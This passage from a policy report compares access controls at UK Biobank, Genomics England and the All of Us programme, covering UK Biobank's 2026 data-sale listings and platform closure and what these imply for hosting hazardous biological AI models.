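UK Biobank's *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* describes exemptions as "rare". By 2026 about 200 institutions held one, compared with about 1,500 that had been allowed to download data before the change, so exemptions were more common than "rare" suggests. They typically lasted until the end of 2026. UK Biobank closed the platform in April 2026 because of the listings and stopped accepting exemption requests in May, which left new applicants with no way to reach the data.

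The exemptions support Bloomfield and colleagues' doubts about training large AI models on health platforms. Missing software and a shortage of GPUs are likely to be common problems for developers of biological AI models. UK Biobank could respond by letting data leave the platform because de-identification and a contract still gave participants some protection. A host that released a hazardous model's weights to solve these problems would lose the control the platform was meant to provide.

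### What the publication counts measure

UKRI's *World's largest genetic project unveils incredible new data*, from the time of the whole-genome release, reports more than 9,000 peer-reviewed papers based on UK Biobank. Judd cites a 2026 figure of 18,000 publications. If the two counts are comparable, about half of all UK Biobank publications have appeared in less than three years.

The platform does not explain all of this growth. In July 2024, two-thirds of active projects still did at least some of their work outside it, and in April 2026 about 1,200 projects with downloaded data were still running. Papers also take a long time to write and publish, so one that appeared in 2025 may use data downloaded in 2022.

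Research on mass-produced papers provides the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (2026), Spick, Onoja and colleagues searched an index of scholarly articles for titles and abstracts that mentioned any of 36 health datasets. They used the counts from 2014 to 2022 to forecast the next three years and compared the forecast with the actual counts. The number of papers mentioning UK Biobank rose 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025, well above the forecast. The number mentioning "genomics", a control, rose 1.4-fold.

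UK Biobank was one of nine datasets where Spick and colleagues saw signs of paper mills, businesses that mass-produce manuscripts for sale. One sign was that titles had become more alike. For four of the nine datasets, the table shows the word whose share of titles rose most.

| Dataset | Growth in papers, 2022 to 2025 | Word | Share of titles in 2022 | Share of titles in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
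| CDC WONDER, US public health statistics | 17.4-fold | trends | 19.7% | 68.8% |
| FinnGen, a Finnish genetic study | 5.5-fold | causal | 17.1% | 30.7% |
| NHANES, a US health survey | 2.4-fold | nhanes | 21.5% | 43.4% |
| UK Biobank | 2.3-fold | risk | 28.5% | 32.5% |

The evidence against UK Biobank papers is fairly weak. Their titles hardly changed, and "risk" is an ordinary word in epidemiology. Papers with a last author in China rose from 463 to 1,596. Spick and colleagues treat this as further evidence, but UK Biobank had also set out to widen international use. Spick and colleagues acknowledge that new data releases could explain some of the growth, and that they analysed publication trends without reviewing individual papers.

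Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found large numbers of NHANES papers that link a single factor to a disease with many causes (*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*). Testing enough such pairs will produce some associations by chance, and many of the papers did not correct for this. UK Biobank requires an application, whereas NHANES is open to anyone, but Rudan, Song and colleagues (2025) warn of a similar surge of weak papers based on UK Biobank data (*Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*). These papers use two-sample Mendelian randomisation, which takes genetic variants as stand-ins for an exposure, such as high cholesterol, and checks whether the same variants are associated with a disease.

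An author can do this without access to any participant's record, because the method uses summary results from earlier genetic studies, which are free to download. Spick and colleagues note that suspect papers on UK Biobank typically used such results. Moving participant-level data to a platform would not have stopped these papers, which add to the publication count without showing that the platform is useful. Spick and colleagues recommend controlling access and also requiring researchers to register each analysis in advance. UK Biobank already vetted its applicants, but the vetting had no effect on people who used only the public summaries.

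A better test of the platform would compare similar projects approved shortly before and after July 2024 by how many were finished, how long they took and what they cost. Imaging projects would have to be compared separately, because researchers reported the worst problems with imaging.

Publication totals also cannot show whether the platform widened access, as UK Biobank hoped in 2020 that it would. *Benchmarking large language models for extracting biobank-derived insights into health and disease* counts 186 applications from the University of Oxford, 74 from Cambridge and 39 from Sun Yat-Sen University in China. Those totals suggest well-equipped British universities have been the heaviest users, but they combine applications made before and after the platform opened.

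## The 2026 UK Biobank data listings and the closure of the platform

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was selling its participants' data on Xianyu, Alibaba's consumer marketplace. Over the next three days, UK Biobank staff looked through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download for free, but three appeared to offer participant-level data. UK Biobank told the government on 20 April, and Alibaba removed the listings. On 23 April UK Biobank closed its platform to all researchers. MPs learned of the case the same day from Ian Murray's *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (2026).

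Most of what is publicly known comes from the report that UK Biobank's oversight committee published in June. The committee was not independent. All five members already sat on other UK Biobank committees, and its secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel, who had taken part in the response. The committee did take advice from an outside risk expert, whom it doesn't name.

### Tracing the listings

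UK Biobank gives researchers coded identifiers in place of names, and it can tell which project received which identifiers. Its analysts could therefore match even a screenshot of a table to an approved project.

| Project the listing led to | What the seller offered | The lead researcher's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | Health records, including diagnosis codes, said to cover all 500,000 participants | A postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a registered colleague's account |
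| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, with the China-Japan Union Hospital | Code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of a data table | The seller's dataset was not the one supplied to the project |
| Tongji Hospital | A table with some health outcomes | A temporary employee who was not registered on the project used a registered researcher's account |

Staff investigated the Second Xiangya listing by posing as a buyer until the seller sent screenshots. A contractor obtained a sample of the Tongji data. The lead researchers at both hospitals then each named a culprit inside their own institution.

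The screenshot in the Beijing listing showed identifiers from the Beijing project, but when that project's lead researcher obtained the dataset from the seller, UK Biobank traced it to a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. In June, the committee still had no clear explanation of how the seller came to have material from both projects. UK Biobank banned all four hospitals in the table, though it may reconsider the two in the Beijing project. A second anonymous tip, on 25 April, concerned MUMDATA, a Chinese platform that teaches medical data analysis. UK Biobank traced a screenshot in its training materials to a project at Soochow University, but couldn't link the dataset that came with the tip to a particular project.

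UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone altered participant-level tables on the platform and then exported them. The committee warns that its account relies heavily on what the institutions and lead researchers said, which UK Biobank had little opportunity to verify. The Second Xiangya project, for example, also held data it had downloaded in earlier years. The platform's logs might show which copy the seller used, but they may be incomplete, and UK Biobank had only begun to review them when the committee reported.

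Nobody knows how many people now have the data. UK Biobank believes that none of the three listings led to a sale, and Murray told MPs that Alibaba thought the same. But sellers on Xianyu deliver data through other channels, such as a cloud drive, so Alibaba might not see every deal. medConfidential (2026), a British medical privacy campaign group, says that the detailed health data "has all leaked." The committee's findings support a weaker claim. Murray said that at least one dataset appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers, but the committee mentions only screenshots from the seller who advertised that many.

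### How records could leave as results

In 2024, UK Biobank blocked downloads of the files it supplied, but not of new files containing the same data. A researcher could open a supplied table, save the columns she wanted for every participant as a new file, and download it along with her charts and regression results. UK Biobank's rules forbade this, but no person or program checked the file's contents.

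An organization hosting hazardous biological AI models could make the same mistake by blocking downloads of the original weights but letting users export their own files. A user could then save the weights under a new name, or retrain the model slightly, and export the result.

Account sharing was a separate weakness. UK Biobank had promoted the platform as giving it "more control over who uses our data", but it had vetted only the account holders, not the people who borrowed their accounts. Each institution confirmed once a year that everyone with access was properly registered, so UK Biobank depended on the institutions to notice any sharing. It is unclear whether the account holders at the two hospitals knew what their colleagues were doing.

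UK Biobank already paid a company to search the internet and the dark web for its data. DNAnexus, which runs the platform, also sent alerts about unusual downloads after they happened. Neither measure led UK Biobank to the listings. The committee's risk expert concluded that without the tip, UK Biobank might not have learned of them.

### "Safe outputs" without an output check

For "safe outputs", UK Biobank still relied on reviewing researchers' publications. Staff compare each paper with the approved project and check that its authors include the registered researchers. This can catch a study that strayed from its stated purpose, but it happens after the results have left the platform and does not cover unpublished files. UK Biobank also advised researchers on how to protect small counts, such as by rounding to a base of at least five, but did not check whether they had done so before results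 left the platform.

In March 2026, before the listings appeared, medConfidential objected in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank claimed to run a TRE "seemingly without output checking", and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes. The first point was correct. The lack of independent assessment is an example of the untested adoption that Culnane and colleagues had criticised.

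UK Biobank says in response that it was already working on an output check. An outside consultancy began helping it draft a specification in March 2025, and UK Biobank (2025) announced in a procurement notice that it planned to buy automated airlock software. It began procurement in February 2026. It preferred to wait for automation because it estimated that manual checks would need more than 80 full-time staff.

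That rebuts the charge that UK Biobank had overlooked the problem, but it also means UK Biobank knowingly ran the risk. Its risk register already ranked the loss or publication of data as its most serious strategic risk. GP records were still off the platform because the platform had no output check, yet researchers could use coded health records from other sources there. The committee acknowledges that a manual airlock could have been ready sooner than an automated one, and apologises that UK Biobank "had not moved quickly enough" in policing how researchers used the data.

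### Copies outside the platform

An output check cannot recover data that researchers have already taken. UK Biobank had once allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data, and about 700 institutions with expired contracts had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies. Some may have deleted the data without confirming it, but UK Biobank would have to audit them to find out which. The committee adds that some institutions may also have taken data from the platform since 2024 in breach of the rules, but it doesn't say how many.

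Some records had already become public by accident. Journals often require researchers to publish their code, and a researcher who uploads a whole project folder may include participants' records. GeekWeek's *Alarm wokół UK Biobank. Badacze mogli przypadkowo publikować wrażliwe dane zdrowotne*, from a Polish technology site, summarises The Guardian's investigation of such files on GitHub, a public code-hosting site. One file listed hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 people, along with each person's sex and month and year of birth. UK Biobank sent about 80 legal takedown notices between July and December 2025, which led to the removal of hundreds of repositories, but copies of some files stayed online elsewhere.

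The Guardian also tested whether such a file could reveal a particular person. With one participant's permission, its journalists used the participant's month and year of birth and one major operation to find a matching record. UK Biobank replies that it has not learned of anyone in 14 years identifying a participant without that person's cooperation. This is weak evidence of safety, because someone who identified a neighbour would have no reason to report it. The committee writes that there is little hard evidence on the risk of identification, and wants outside researchers to study it, including how far newer AI models increase it.

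The committee wants to reduce the number of copies of the data to prevent accidental publication. A researcher who has only code on her own computer cannot upload participants' records with it. UK Biobank's contract allows it to audit whether institutions have deleted data, and the committee wants UK Biobank to use that power where the risk is greatest. The committee also wants incentives for the remaining projects to move to the platform.

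### The committee's recommendations

The committee made nine recommendations, and UK Biobank's board accepted them all. Besides removing old copies, installing an airlock and studying re-identification, UK Biobank is to:

- report serious incidents to a standing committee of the board within 24 hours;
- be able to contact every participant on the same day;
- commission an outside review of the security of its systems;
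- review how it approves and monitors researchers, including whether to punish misuse more severely;
- set up its own security team to look for misuse and leaked data;
- decide again how much risk of losing data the board will accept.

The first two items respond to delays in April. The executives did not inform the full board until a week after the anonymous email. UK Biobank wrote to about 425,000 participants and sent the last letters on 7 May, two weeks after the story became public. By 22 May, 276 people had asked to withdraw from the study, and 158 of them, about one in 2,700 of those contacted, had confirmed their withdrawal. An earlier news story about Chinese researchers' use of the data had led to 166 withdrawals. The committee found that participants were angriest about learning of the incident from the news.

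In *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data*, the Health Research Authority welcomed the closure and announced an inquiry into whether anyone had seriously breached the study's ethics approval. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, was considering whether a third party had committed a crime. The UK government promised guidance on the control of research data, and in July the Department of Health and Social Care set out expectations for access to genomic data in *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026).

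### The effects of the closure

UK Biobank began closing the platform at 10:45 am on 23 April and ended every running analysis. At 12:15 pm it emailed 28,582 researchers to say that the platform should be available again in early May. The committee later called this timing unrealistic.

By 7 May, UK Biobank's support team had received 97 requests about the incident, compared with 1,182 about ordinary matters. Researchers reported missed or threatened thesis deadlines, conference submissions, annual reports and milestones for funded work. Senior staff heard similar concerns privately from academics and companies. Most people who wrote in accepted that UK Biobank had to close the platform, but they were losing patience with the lack of a timetable. The low number of requests is a poor measure of the eventual harm, because researchers then still expected to be back at work within days or weeks.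 The committee does not estimate how many projects the closure delayed or what it cost them.

UK Biobank covered some of the direct costs. In *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP*, its chief executive, Collins, told researchers that they would not be charged for storage after 22 April or for analyses that the closure had interrupted. UK Biobank also added six months to every project and to any computing credits, according to *Re-opening the UKB-RAP*. The extension helps a permanent laboratory, but it does not pay a postdoctoral researcher's salary for another six months or extend a doctoral student's funding. By late October, the closure had also lasted longer than the extension.

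People who had not yet started their research were worse off, because UK Biobank stopped accepting applications. It also closed the applications it was already considering, so those applicants would have to apply again, according to UK Biobank's *My application was under review when the UKB-RAP closed* (2026). It stopped adding data too, and UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the likely date for the next release.

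The closure was probably hardest on researchers who had moved to the platform, as UK Biobank wanted, because projects with valid download contracts still had their copies of the data. It also confirmed the imaging researchers' 2024 warning about the risk of depending on UK Biobank. A shared enclave for hazardous biological models would create a similar dependence, so a breach by a few users could stop everyone's work, possibly during an outbreak.

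### The planned output checks

Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced that the platform would reopen in phases from September. At first, researchers would be able to analyse data but not export any results. Later in 2026, staff would start checking a limited number of files by hand. An automated system would eventually handle all results.

UK Biobank is buying the automated system in two parts, the airlock and a "decision engine" that will use AI to inspect each file and reduce the number a person has to review. Under the committee's timetable, the airlock is due in October or November 2026 and the decision engine between April and June 2027. NHS England could then assess the platform for accreditation by the end of 2027.

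UK Biobank has given several dates for full automation. In April, Collins expected it around the end of 2026, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. The committee's summary and his later message to researchers both give early 2027. The detailed timetable in the committee's annex is the least optimistic and probably the most reliable. Until the decision engine works, how fast staff can read files will limit how much research leaves the platform.

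The committee is too confident when it writes that an incident like the one in April "should no longer be possible" once UK Biobank has either kind of output check. A competent checker would notice a table with one row for each participant, which is what UK Biobank believes the culprits exported. But a user could still photograph the screen, and a determined one could try to hide records in a file that looks like an ordinary result.

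Trained AI models are harder to check than tables, because a checker can see individual records in a table but cannot tell from a file of weights what a model has memorised. The committee sees a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participant-level data to reproduce the records. It asks for a quick review of this problem and does not yet propose a rule for exporting models.

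UK Biobank is also restricting uploads. It used to let users bring in data with "no restrictions on data type or size". Uploads from untrusted sources will now go through a counterpart to the airlock, according to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*. Uploads also affect export security, because a user could bring in software that disguises or encrypts records before they reach the output check.

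The login rules are changing as well. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* lists compulsory two-factor authentication, a 15-minute limit on inactive sessions, and restrictions on data transfers. These measures will make it harder to use a colleague's account without their knowledge. They will do little to stop colleagues from lending their accounts, since they can usually share a login code as easily as a password.

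### What had reopened by December 2026

UK Biobank set three conditions for restoring access. Outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, and the public bodies that supply health records had to approve the new controls. Researchers and their institutions also had to be up to date with training, annual reports and the deletion of data from finished projects. The last condition gives universities a strong reason to find their old copies of the data, but it could also keep out a researcher who has met the requirements if a colleague at the same university has not confirmed a deletion.

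The platform did not reopen in early September as researchers had hoped. On 14 September, one researcher commented below Collins' announcement to ask whether users could at least continue their analyses without downloading anything. On 22 October, Collins announced that an independent security company had approved the platform, but that UK Biobank was still waiting for the government and the national health data controllers. SC Media reports that UK Biobank was also still barring some researchers who had not removed participants' data from their private code repositories.

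On 13 November, *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), by the Chinese news organisation Caixin, still described the reopening as yet to happen. The latest sign of progress is the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), an invitation to a meeting on 16 December "with the dataset reopening". A UK Biobank trainer was to explain the staged reopening, and the user group would discuss what researchers could take off the platform. The invitation does not say that anyone had regained access, so the reopening was either close or already under way.

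## Genomics England's research environment and its airlock

In 2026 UK Biobank was still buying an output check, but Genomics England already had one. Its staff read every file before it leaves the platform. The Department of Health and Social Care owns the company, which was set up in 2013 to sequence 100,000 genomes from NHS patients with rare conditions or cancer. It now also arranges genome sequencing for routine NHS care and runs the National Genomic Research Library, a collection of genomes and health records for research.

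According to Genomics England's governance framework of August 2024, the library holds participants' genomes, hospital records, medication histories and scans, along with samples of blood, saliva and tumours. The participants come from the original project, routine NHS sequencing, a study of newborn babies and research on COVID-19. Their health records keep growing throughout their lives.

Genomics England staff remove names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers, but the company acknowledges it cannot guarantee anonymity. A doctor might recognise a patient they have treated for a very rare condition, for example. Researchers work on a virtual desktop with no internet access, which Genomics England's *Importing and exporting files using the Airlock* compares to "a reading library rather than a lending library".

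### Joining and registering a project

An academic can join if her university, hospital or research charity has signed an agreement that makes it responsible for its researchers. She can work outside the UK, except in countries that Genomics England excludes on government advice. *Join as an academic researcher* allows up to 10 working days for reviewing her application. Her institution confirms that she works there, she takes a 30- to 60-minute online course, and her account opens within two working days after she passes.

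After vetting, a company applies to the Access Review Committee, an independent panel that includes people whose own data are in the library. Genomics England's *Access Review Committee (ARC) Application Guidance* (2025) asks for a summary that a non-scientist could understand, the team's track record, any past breaches of data rules, and an account of how patients have helped shape the research. The committee has no strict marking scheme and dislikes inflated claims, which it regards as a "sales pitch". Genomics England expects the company to have arranged scientific and ethical review of the proposal beforehand, because it does not carry out those reviews itself.

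The committee decides only on each company's first project. Staff assess later ones against the same criteria and also approve academic projects on the committee's behalf. Genomics England refuses any use of the data for insurance, marketing, paternity testing or police work.

Under Genomics England's *Research Network Code of Conduct* (2025), a new academic member has three months to register a project or join an existing one. The project must be approved before any analysis starts and at least a month before the first request to export results. Sato and O'Donovan, two members of staff, explain in *Airlock* that the month ensures their colleagues know about all the research taking place. Members lose access if they do not log in for six months, and they must complete an annual audit of their projects.

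### From request to decision

A researcher who wants to take out a table fills in a form on the airlock website. Genomics England's *How to use the Airlock application to import and export files* sets out what she has to provide:

- her project's registration number;
- a description of everything in the file, clear enough for someone outside her field;
- her reasons for exporting it and everything she plans to do with it;
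- a list of the participants whose data went into it, where relevant.

If she has made notes by hand, she must type them up and submit them too. She may not take screenshots or copy data from the screen. Genomics England cannot physically stop her from doing either, so it relies on deterrence and reserves the right to ban everyone at her institution and to sue. The threat of a ban gives her colleagues a reason to care about her conduct, though a ban would also punish people who knew nothing about it.

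A member of the airlock team checks that a researcher's project is old enough and that her file fits the project's stated aims. The team rejects files that contain malware or that it cannot open. According to Sato and O'Donovan, it sorts data into five tiers of risk. Participant identifiers and raw DNA sequences are in the first tier, and the team almost always refuses them. Programming scripts and notes on methods are in the fifth tier and get much less scrutiny.

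Difficult requests go to a committee of six, at least two of whom must approve. Its members' expertise includes clinical genomics, machine learning, ethics and data governance, and their decisions become "case law" for later requests. These precedents should make decisions more consistent while leaving more room for judgement than a fixed rule would.

Genomics England's *How we process your application to import and export data* gives a maximum review time of seven working days if the researcher answers questions promptly, which can extend to ten during busy periods or when committee members are absent. If the team rejects a file, it explains why and suggests changes. Sato and O'Donovan do not give the number of requests, the share refused or how long reviews take in practice.

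Even after results pass the airlock, Genomics England's *Publication Policy* (2025) requires researchers to send in the finished manuscript before they submit it to a journal. Staff check it for identifiable data and for consistency with the registered project, but do not judge the science. They may use AI tools for this unless the researcher opts out. Posters, slides and theses must go through the same review. Researchers also need airlock approval to add their findings to public databases such as ClinVar, which collects interpretations of genetic variants.

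| Step for an academic | Stated time |
|---|---|
| Review of the application to join | Up to 10 working days |
| Confirmation by the institution | Depends on the institution |
| Training | 30 to 60 minutes |
| Opening of the account | Up to 2 working days |
| Wait between project approval and first export request | 30 days |
| Airlock review | Up to 7 working days, sometimes 10 |
| Manuscript review | 10 working days |

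Together, these stages can take up to about eleven weeks, not counting the institution's confirmation, the approval of the project and any analysis that takes longer than the 30-day wait. This is a modest delay for a study that lasts a year or more. It would matter much more in an outbreak, when the 30-day wait alone could use up the period in which a result was most useful.

### What may leave

The rules in Genomics England's *What you can and can't export* are more detailed than a single minimum count.

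| Content | Allowed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of patients with a condition | Counts of 5 or more; smaller ones shown as "<5" | Exact counts of 1 to 4 |
| Ages | Ranges, normally of ten years | Exact ages and years of birth |
| Figures | Graphs that hide counts below 5 | Graphs from which a reader can read off a count below 5 |
| Genetic variants | Lists of fewer than 300, chosen for their significance | Bulk lists with counts of very rare variants |
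| Code | Scripts without participant data | Scripts containing participant identifiers |
| Trained models | Test statistics and suitable outputs | The model itself |

In one of the company's fictional examples, a table lists 8 patients with skin cancer, 11 with lung cancer and "<5" with breast cancer, with a total of 22, so a reader can subtract to find that 3 patients have breast cancer. The airlock team would accept the table if the total read "20-24". In another example, a researcher groups four lung cancer patients into ten-year age bands but states that the youngest is 33. Only one patient is in the band from 31 to 40, so the summary reveals that patient's exact age.

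Bulk lists of variants typically come from genome-wide association studies, which test very large numbers of variants for a link to a disease or trait. In these lists, the rarer version of each variant must make up at least 0.5% of the copies in the study and appear at least 20 times. People have two copies of most of their DNA, so a study of 1,000 people has 2,000 copies. Because 0.5% of 2,000 is 10, the minimum of 20 applies. In a study of 10,000 people, 0.5% is 100 copies, so the percentage is the stricter test.

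To guard against differencing, reviewers also consider whether someone could combine a file with earlier exports. Genomics England describes a systematic comparison for files that use the public sample identifiers it issues, which let scientists link results on the same tumour or patient across several papers. It reviews any request that uses these identifiers alongside all previous exports that used them. For ordinary files, reviewers could make a similar comparison using the list of participants that each researcher submits, but Genomics England's rules don't specify how often they do.

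### When one patient is the finding

Minimum counts suit epidemiology, where a table usually still answers the question after the researcher hides or merges its smallest groups. But a study of a rare disease may have only one patient to report. If the finding is that a particular variant explains one child's symptoms, a rule that suppressed every count below five would suppress the whole result.

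Genomics England avoids this by treating the variant and the patient's description differently. A researcher can generally export one person's variant if she removes the identifiers and explains why she needs data on an individual, but the description has to be vague. The company would reject "49 years old, had an appendectomy in 2016 and has Dyslexia" but accept an age of 40 to 50, an appendectomy and a specific learning disability. Genomics England's *Individual level data and case studies* says a description should fit at least five participants in the library, and suggests that researchers search for their own terms and submit the counts.

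Suppose a child has epilepsy, a cleft palate and an unusual heart defect. Many participants may have epilepsy, but perhaps only this child has all three. The researcher could publish the variant with the word "epilepsy", but not with the combination that would help another doctor recognise the same disease.

To publish the full description, she has to ask the clinician who recruited the patient to seek further consent. Some clinicians do not reply. In a written question at Genomics England's training session *Using GEL data for publications and reports, October 2025* (2025), one user asked whether researchers could publish if they never received a response, and was told "No, absolutely not". A clinician's failure to reply can therefore stop a paper from being published, even if the patient would have agreed.

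A study of one family suits a student's short project, but consent may not arrive before the deadline. Genomics England advises students to black out individual data in the thesis and show their examiners the originals inside the research environment. It can also admit a journal's reviewers, and will arrange this with the journal so that the author does not learn who they are.

Even this compromise allows more than participants were promised. Their consent materials state that researchers "can't copy or take away any of your individual data". Taken literally, that rules out exporting even one person's variant. Genomics England in effect reads it as a promise that nobody outside will be able to identify participants.

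An organisation hosting hazardous biological models could adopt the practice of bringing examiners and reviewers into its research environment, but not the consent route. Consent works only where one person bears the risk and can choose to accept it, and nobody can consent for everyone a dangerous virus might infect.

### Sending diagnoses back to the NHS

A variant that explains a patient's illness is useful to that patient even if no one publishes it. Researchers report such findings on a separate form in the airlock tool. According to Genomics England's *Reporting potential diagnoses and contacting clinicians*, a variant in a gene already linked to the patient's kind of symptoms goes to an NHS genomic laboratory. If the link between gene and disease is new, the researcher should ask to collaborate with the patient's clinician instead.

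The researcher does not need to know who the patient is, because a small team at Genomics England holds the key that connects each record to a name and can contact the patient's doctors. According to Genomics England's *100,000 Genomes Project*, the company's clinical team first assesses how well the variant fits the patient's symptoms. NHS scientists then formally assess good candidates themselves and, where appropriate, issue a new diagnostic report.

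Reports of diagnoses go to the laboratories in batches, unless the researcher marks one as urgent. Genomics England's help pages include a question from someone who had reported a diagnosis, heard nothing and wanted to know whether it had reached the doctor. The governance framework deliberately sets a high standard of evidence because a wrong diagnosis could cause harm. It does not give the number of diagnoses returned.

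This route delivers sensitive information only to the people who can act on it, which excludes even the researcher who made the discovery. An enclave for pathogen data could use a similar route to tell a vaccine developer or a public health agency about a finding too hazardous to publish.

### Bringing in data and software

Files also enter through the airlock. The researcher states where the data came from and whether she has permission to use them, and the team checks this and scans the files for malware. Files larger than 5 gigabytes need a special arrangement. If Genomics England pays for the import, it may let other researchers use the data, unless the owner's terms or the original consent forbid it. The researcher can ask for a period of exclusive use before the data are shared.

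A team with records on its own patients can therefore analyse them alongside the library's. The team can ask to take data out only if the work is impossible inside the environment and the service desk has failed to find a solution. It can take only summary data, which it must use for the stated purpose and then delete. It must also bring the results back in and apply again before publishing them. UK Biobank's exemptions, by contrast, let researchers download participants' scans.

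Software causes trouble more often. Researchers often pack a program and everything it needs into a single file called a container. At the October 2025 session, one user was trying to convert containers from Docker, a common format, to Singularity, the format the environment requires. The user asked whether every small fix would need another upload and review, whether staff could check only what had changed, and what to do about containers that download components from the internet. Staff answered aloud, and the written record does not include their replies.

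Another user had requested an export the previous week and had heard nothing since an initial response. The airlock team found that it had already approved the file, so the notification had probably failed. Because a help session attracts people with problems, these questions can't establish how common the problems are. They do show that a rule against unreviewed software most hinders people who revise their tools often, as most developers of AI models do.

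### Trained models

UK Biobank has yet to settle a rule for exporting trained models, but Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* prohibits it. Researchers may import a model, train one inside the research environment and export its results. The company will not approve a project whose aim is to train a model and take it away.

The 2024 governance framework had listed "new analytic models and algorithms" among the ways findings might leave, so the company's documents are not entirely consistent. Genomics England is reviewing the policy, and staff told the October 2025 session that they could not guarantee exports would ever be possible. A separate rule bars binary files, which people cannot read as text, from passing through the airlock. This would block most models anyway, because developers usually store weights in that form.

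The ban is easy to apply because reviewers do not have to work out what a model has memorised. However, a team that trains a model to recognise disease-causing variants can publish its accuracy, but other scientists cannot run the model on their own patients' data unless they bring those data into the environment. Preventing outside use would be the purpose of an enclave for a hazardous biological model, although each exported result could still carry some of the hazard.

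### Research output

Sato and O'Donovan credit the airlock with more than 400 peer-reviewed papers and over 100 abstracts, and their chart covers the two years to August 2025. Researchers using UK Biobank publish far more, but the two resources differ too much in size, age and subject for the gap to show how much research an output check prevents. The difference in volume probably helps explain why Genomics England can review every file by hand and why UK Biobank chose to wait for automation.

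An enclave for hazardous biological data might be closer to Genomics England in scale. If Pannu is right that the strictest data levels would affect only a few dozen laboratories, a small team could plausibly read everything they wanted to export, as long as the exports did not include models or thousands of designed sequences at a time.

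## Tiered access and publication rules in the All of Us Researcher Workbench

The All of Us Research Program, run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), lets researchers download their own results, whereas staff at Genomics England read every file before it leaves the platform. All of Us relies on training, alarms and penalties to keep participants' records on its platform. The programme began enrolling volunteers nationally in 2018 and aims to collect health data on at least a million people in the US. Its 2026 release covered more than 747,000 participants and included 535,000 whole genomes, according to Becaris Publishing's *NIH Expands All of Us into World's Largest Integrated Genomic and EHR*. Vanderbilt University Medical Center manages the data, and researchers analyse them on a cloud platform called the Researcher Workbench.

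### What each tier holds

The All of Us Research Program's *Data Access Framework* divides the programme's data into three main tiers, none of which includes names, addresses or medical record numbers.

| Tier | Contents | Main alterations | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Summary statistics | Counts rounded up to a multiple of 20; ages in bands | Anyone |
| Registered | Participant-level health records, surveys, measurements and data from wearable devices | Dates shifted; locations smaller than a state removed; small categories merged; people over 89 left out | Cleared researchers |
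| Controlled | The same kinds of data in more detail, plus genomes | Fewer alterations | Cleared researchers whose institution's agreement covers this tier |

In the public tier, a count of 1,245 appears as 1,260. In the registered tier, the programme moves all of a participant's dates back by the same random number of days, between 1 and 365. If the shift is 100 days, a diagnosis on 10 March and an operation on 24 March become 30 November and 14 December. The dates are still two weeks apart, so a researcher can study how long patients wait for surgery, but not whether the diagnosis is more common in winter.

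Merging categories limits research on minorities more than other research. The registered tier puts every sexual orientation other than "straight" into one group, so researchers can't use that tier to compare gay and bisexual participants.

The programme chose these alterations after calculating how often a combination such as age, sex and state would single somebody out. *A decade of research on genetic privacy*, a review from a research centre at Vanderbilt University, describes a study that estimated the risk of re-identification for 329,084 participants, assuming an attacker who already knew that the target had joined the programme. According to the review, the risk in well-maintained databases is currently small but not trivial, though its authors are closer to the programme than an outside assessor would be.

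### Clearing the person instead of the project

A researcher can apply only if her institution has signed a data use agreement, which covers either the registered tier alone or both restricted tiers. She then creates an account, verifies her identity electronically, completes training in responsible research and signs a code of conduct. She has to renew the training and the signature every year. Some institutions also require their own approval for the controlled tier.

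The programme calls the resulting clearance a data passport. A researcher who holds one can open a workspace for a new study without asking a committee. She describes the study in plain language, and the programme publishes the description with her name. Using the data for another purpose requires another workspace and another description. She can invite colleagues who have clearance for the same tier.

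This is possible because participants consented to general research use rather than to particular studies. The programme's ethics board, the All of Us IRB (2021), also decided that work on controlled-tier data does not count as research on human subjects, so the board does not need to review individual projects.

Most oversight happens after the work has begun. A Resource Access Board, which includes participants' representatives, can read researchers' project descriptions or search them for keywords. Anyone, including a participant, can ask the board to examine a project that might stigmatise a group. A researcher who is unsure can ask for the board's opinion in advance, and the board can then forbid the project. These checks all rely on the researcher's own description, which is the weakness Culnane and colleagues saw in project review.

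That weakness matters less for privacy than it would for hazardous biology. Re-identifying participants is forbidden whatever the study is about, but the intended use is much of what the host of a dangerous model would need to know. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore require approval of each use from BDL-3 upwards. All of Us has also added steps for its most sensitive data. The July 2026 edition of the All of Us Research Program's *Glossary* describes a "Controlled Tier Plus" for specialised projects, which requires a further application.

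The framework also included a promise to open the registered tier to community scientists who don't belong to an institution after an initial trial period, but the All of Us Research Program still admits only researchers whose institutions have signed an agreement.

### Time from registration to access

*Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (Bick, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers took a median of 28.6 hours after first registering to complete every requirement. The fastest tenth finished within 48 minutes, and the slowest tenth took more than 14.9 days. The paper contrasts this with the weeks or months it can take to prepare a project application and have a board review it.

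The comparison is fair for a second or third project, which needs no new clearance. It slightly understates the wait for a newcomer, because the figures apply to researchers whose institutions had already signed the agreement. A university's lawyers may take much longer than 28 hours to negotiate a contract. ORAU, which helps institutions through the process, says that access follows within a week of Vanderbilt approving a signed agreement, but that week doesn't include the negotiation.

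### The rule of 20

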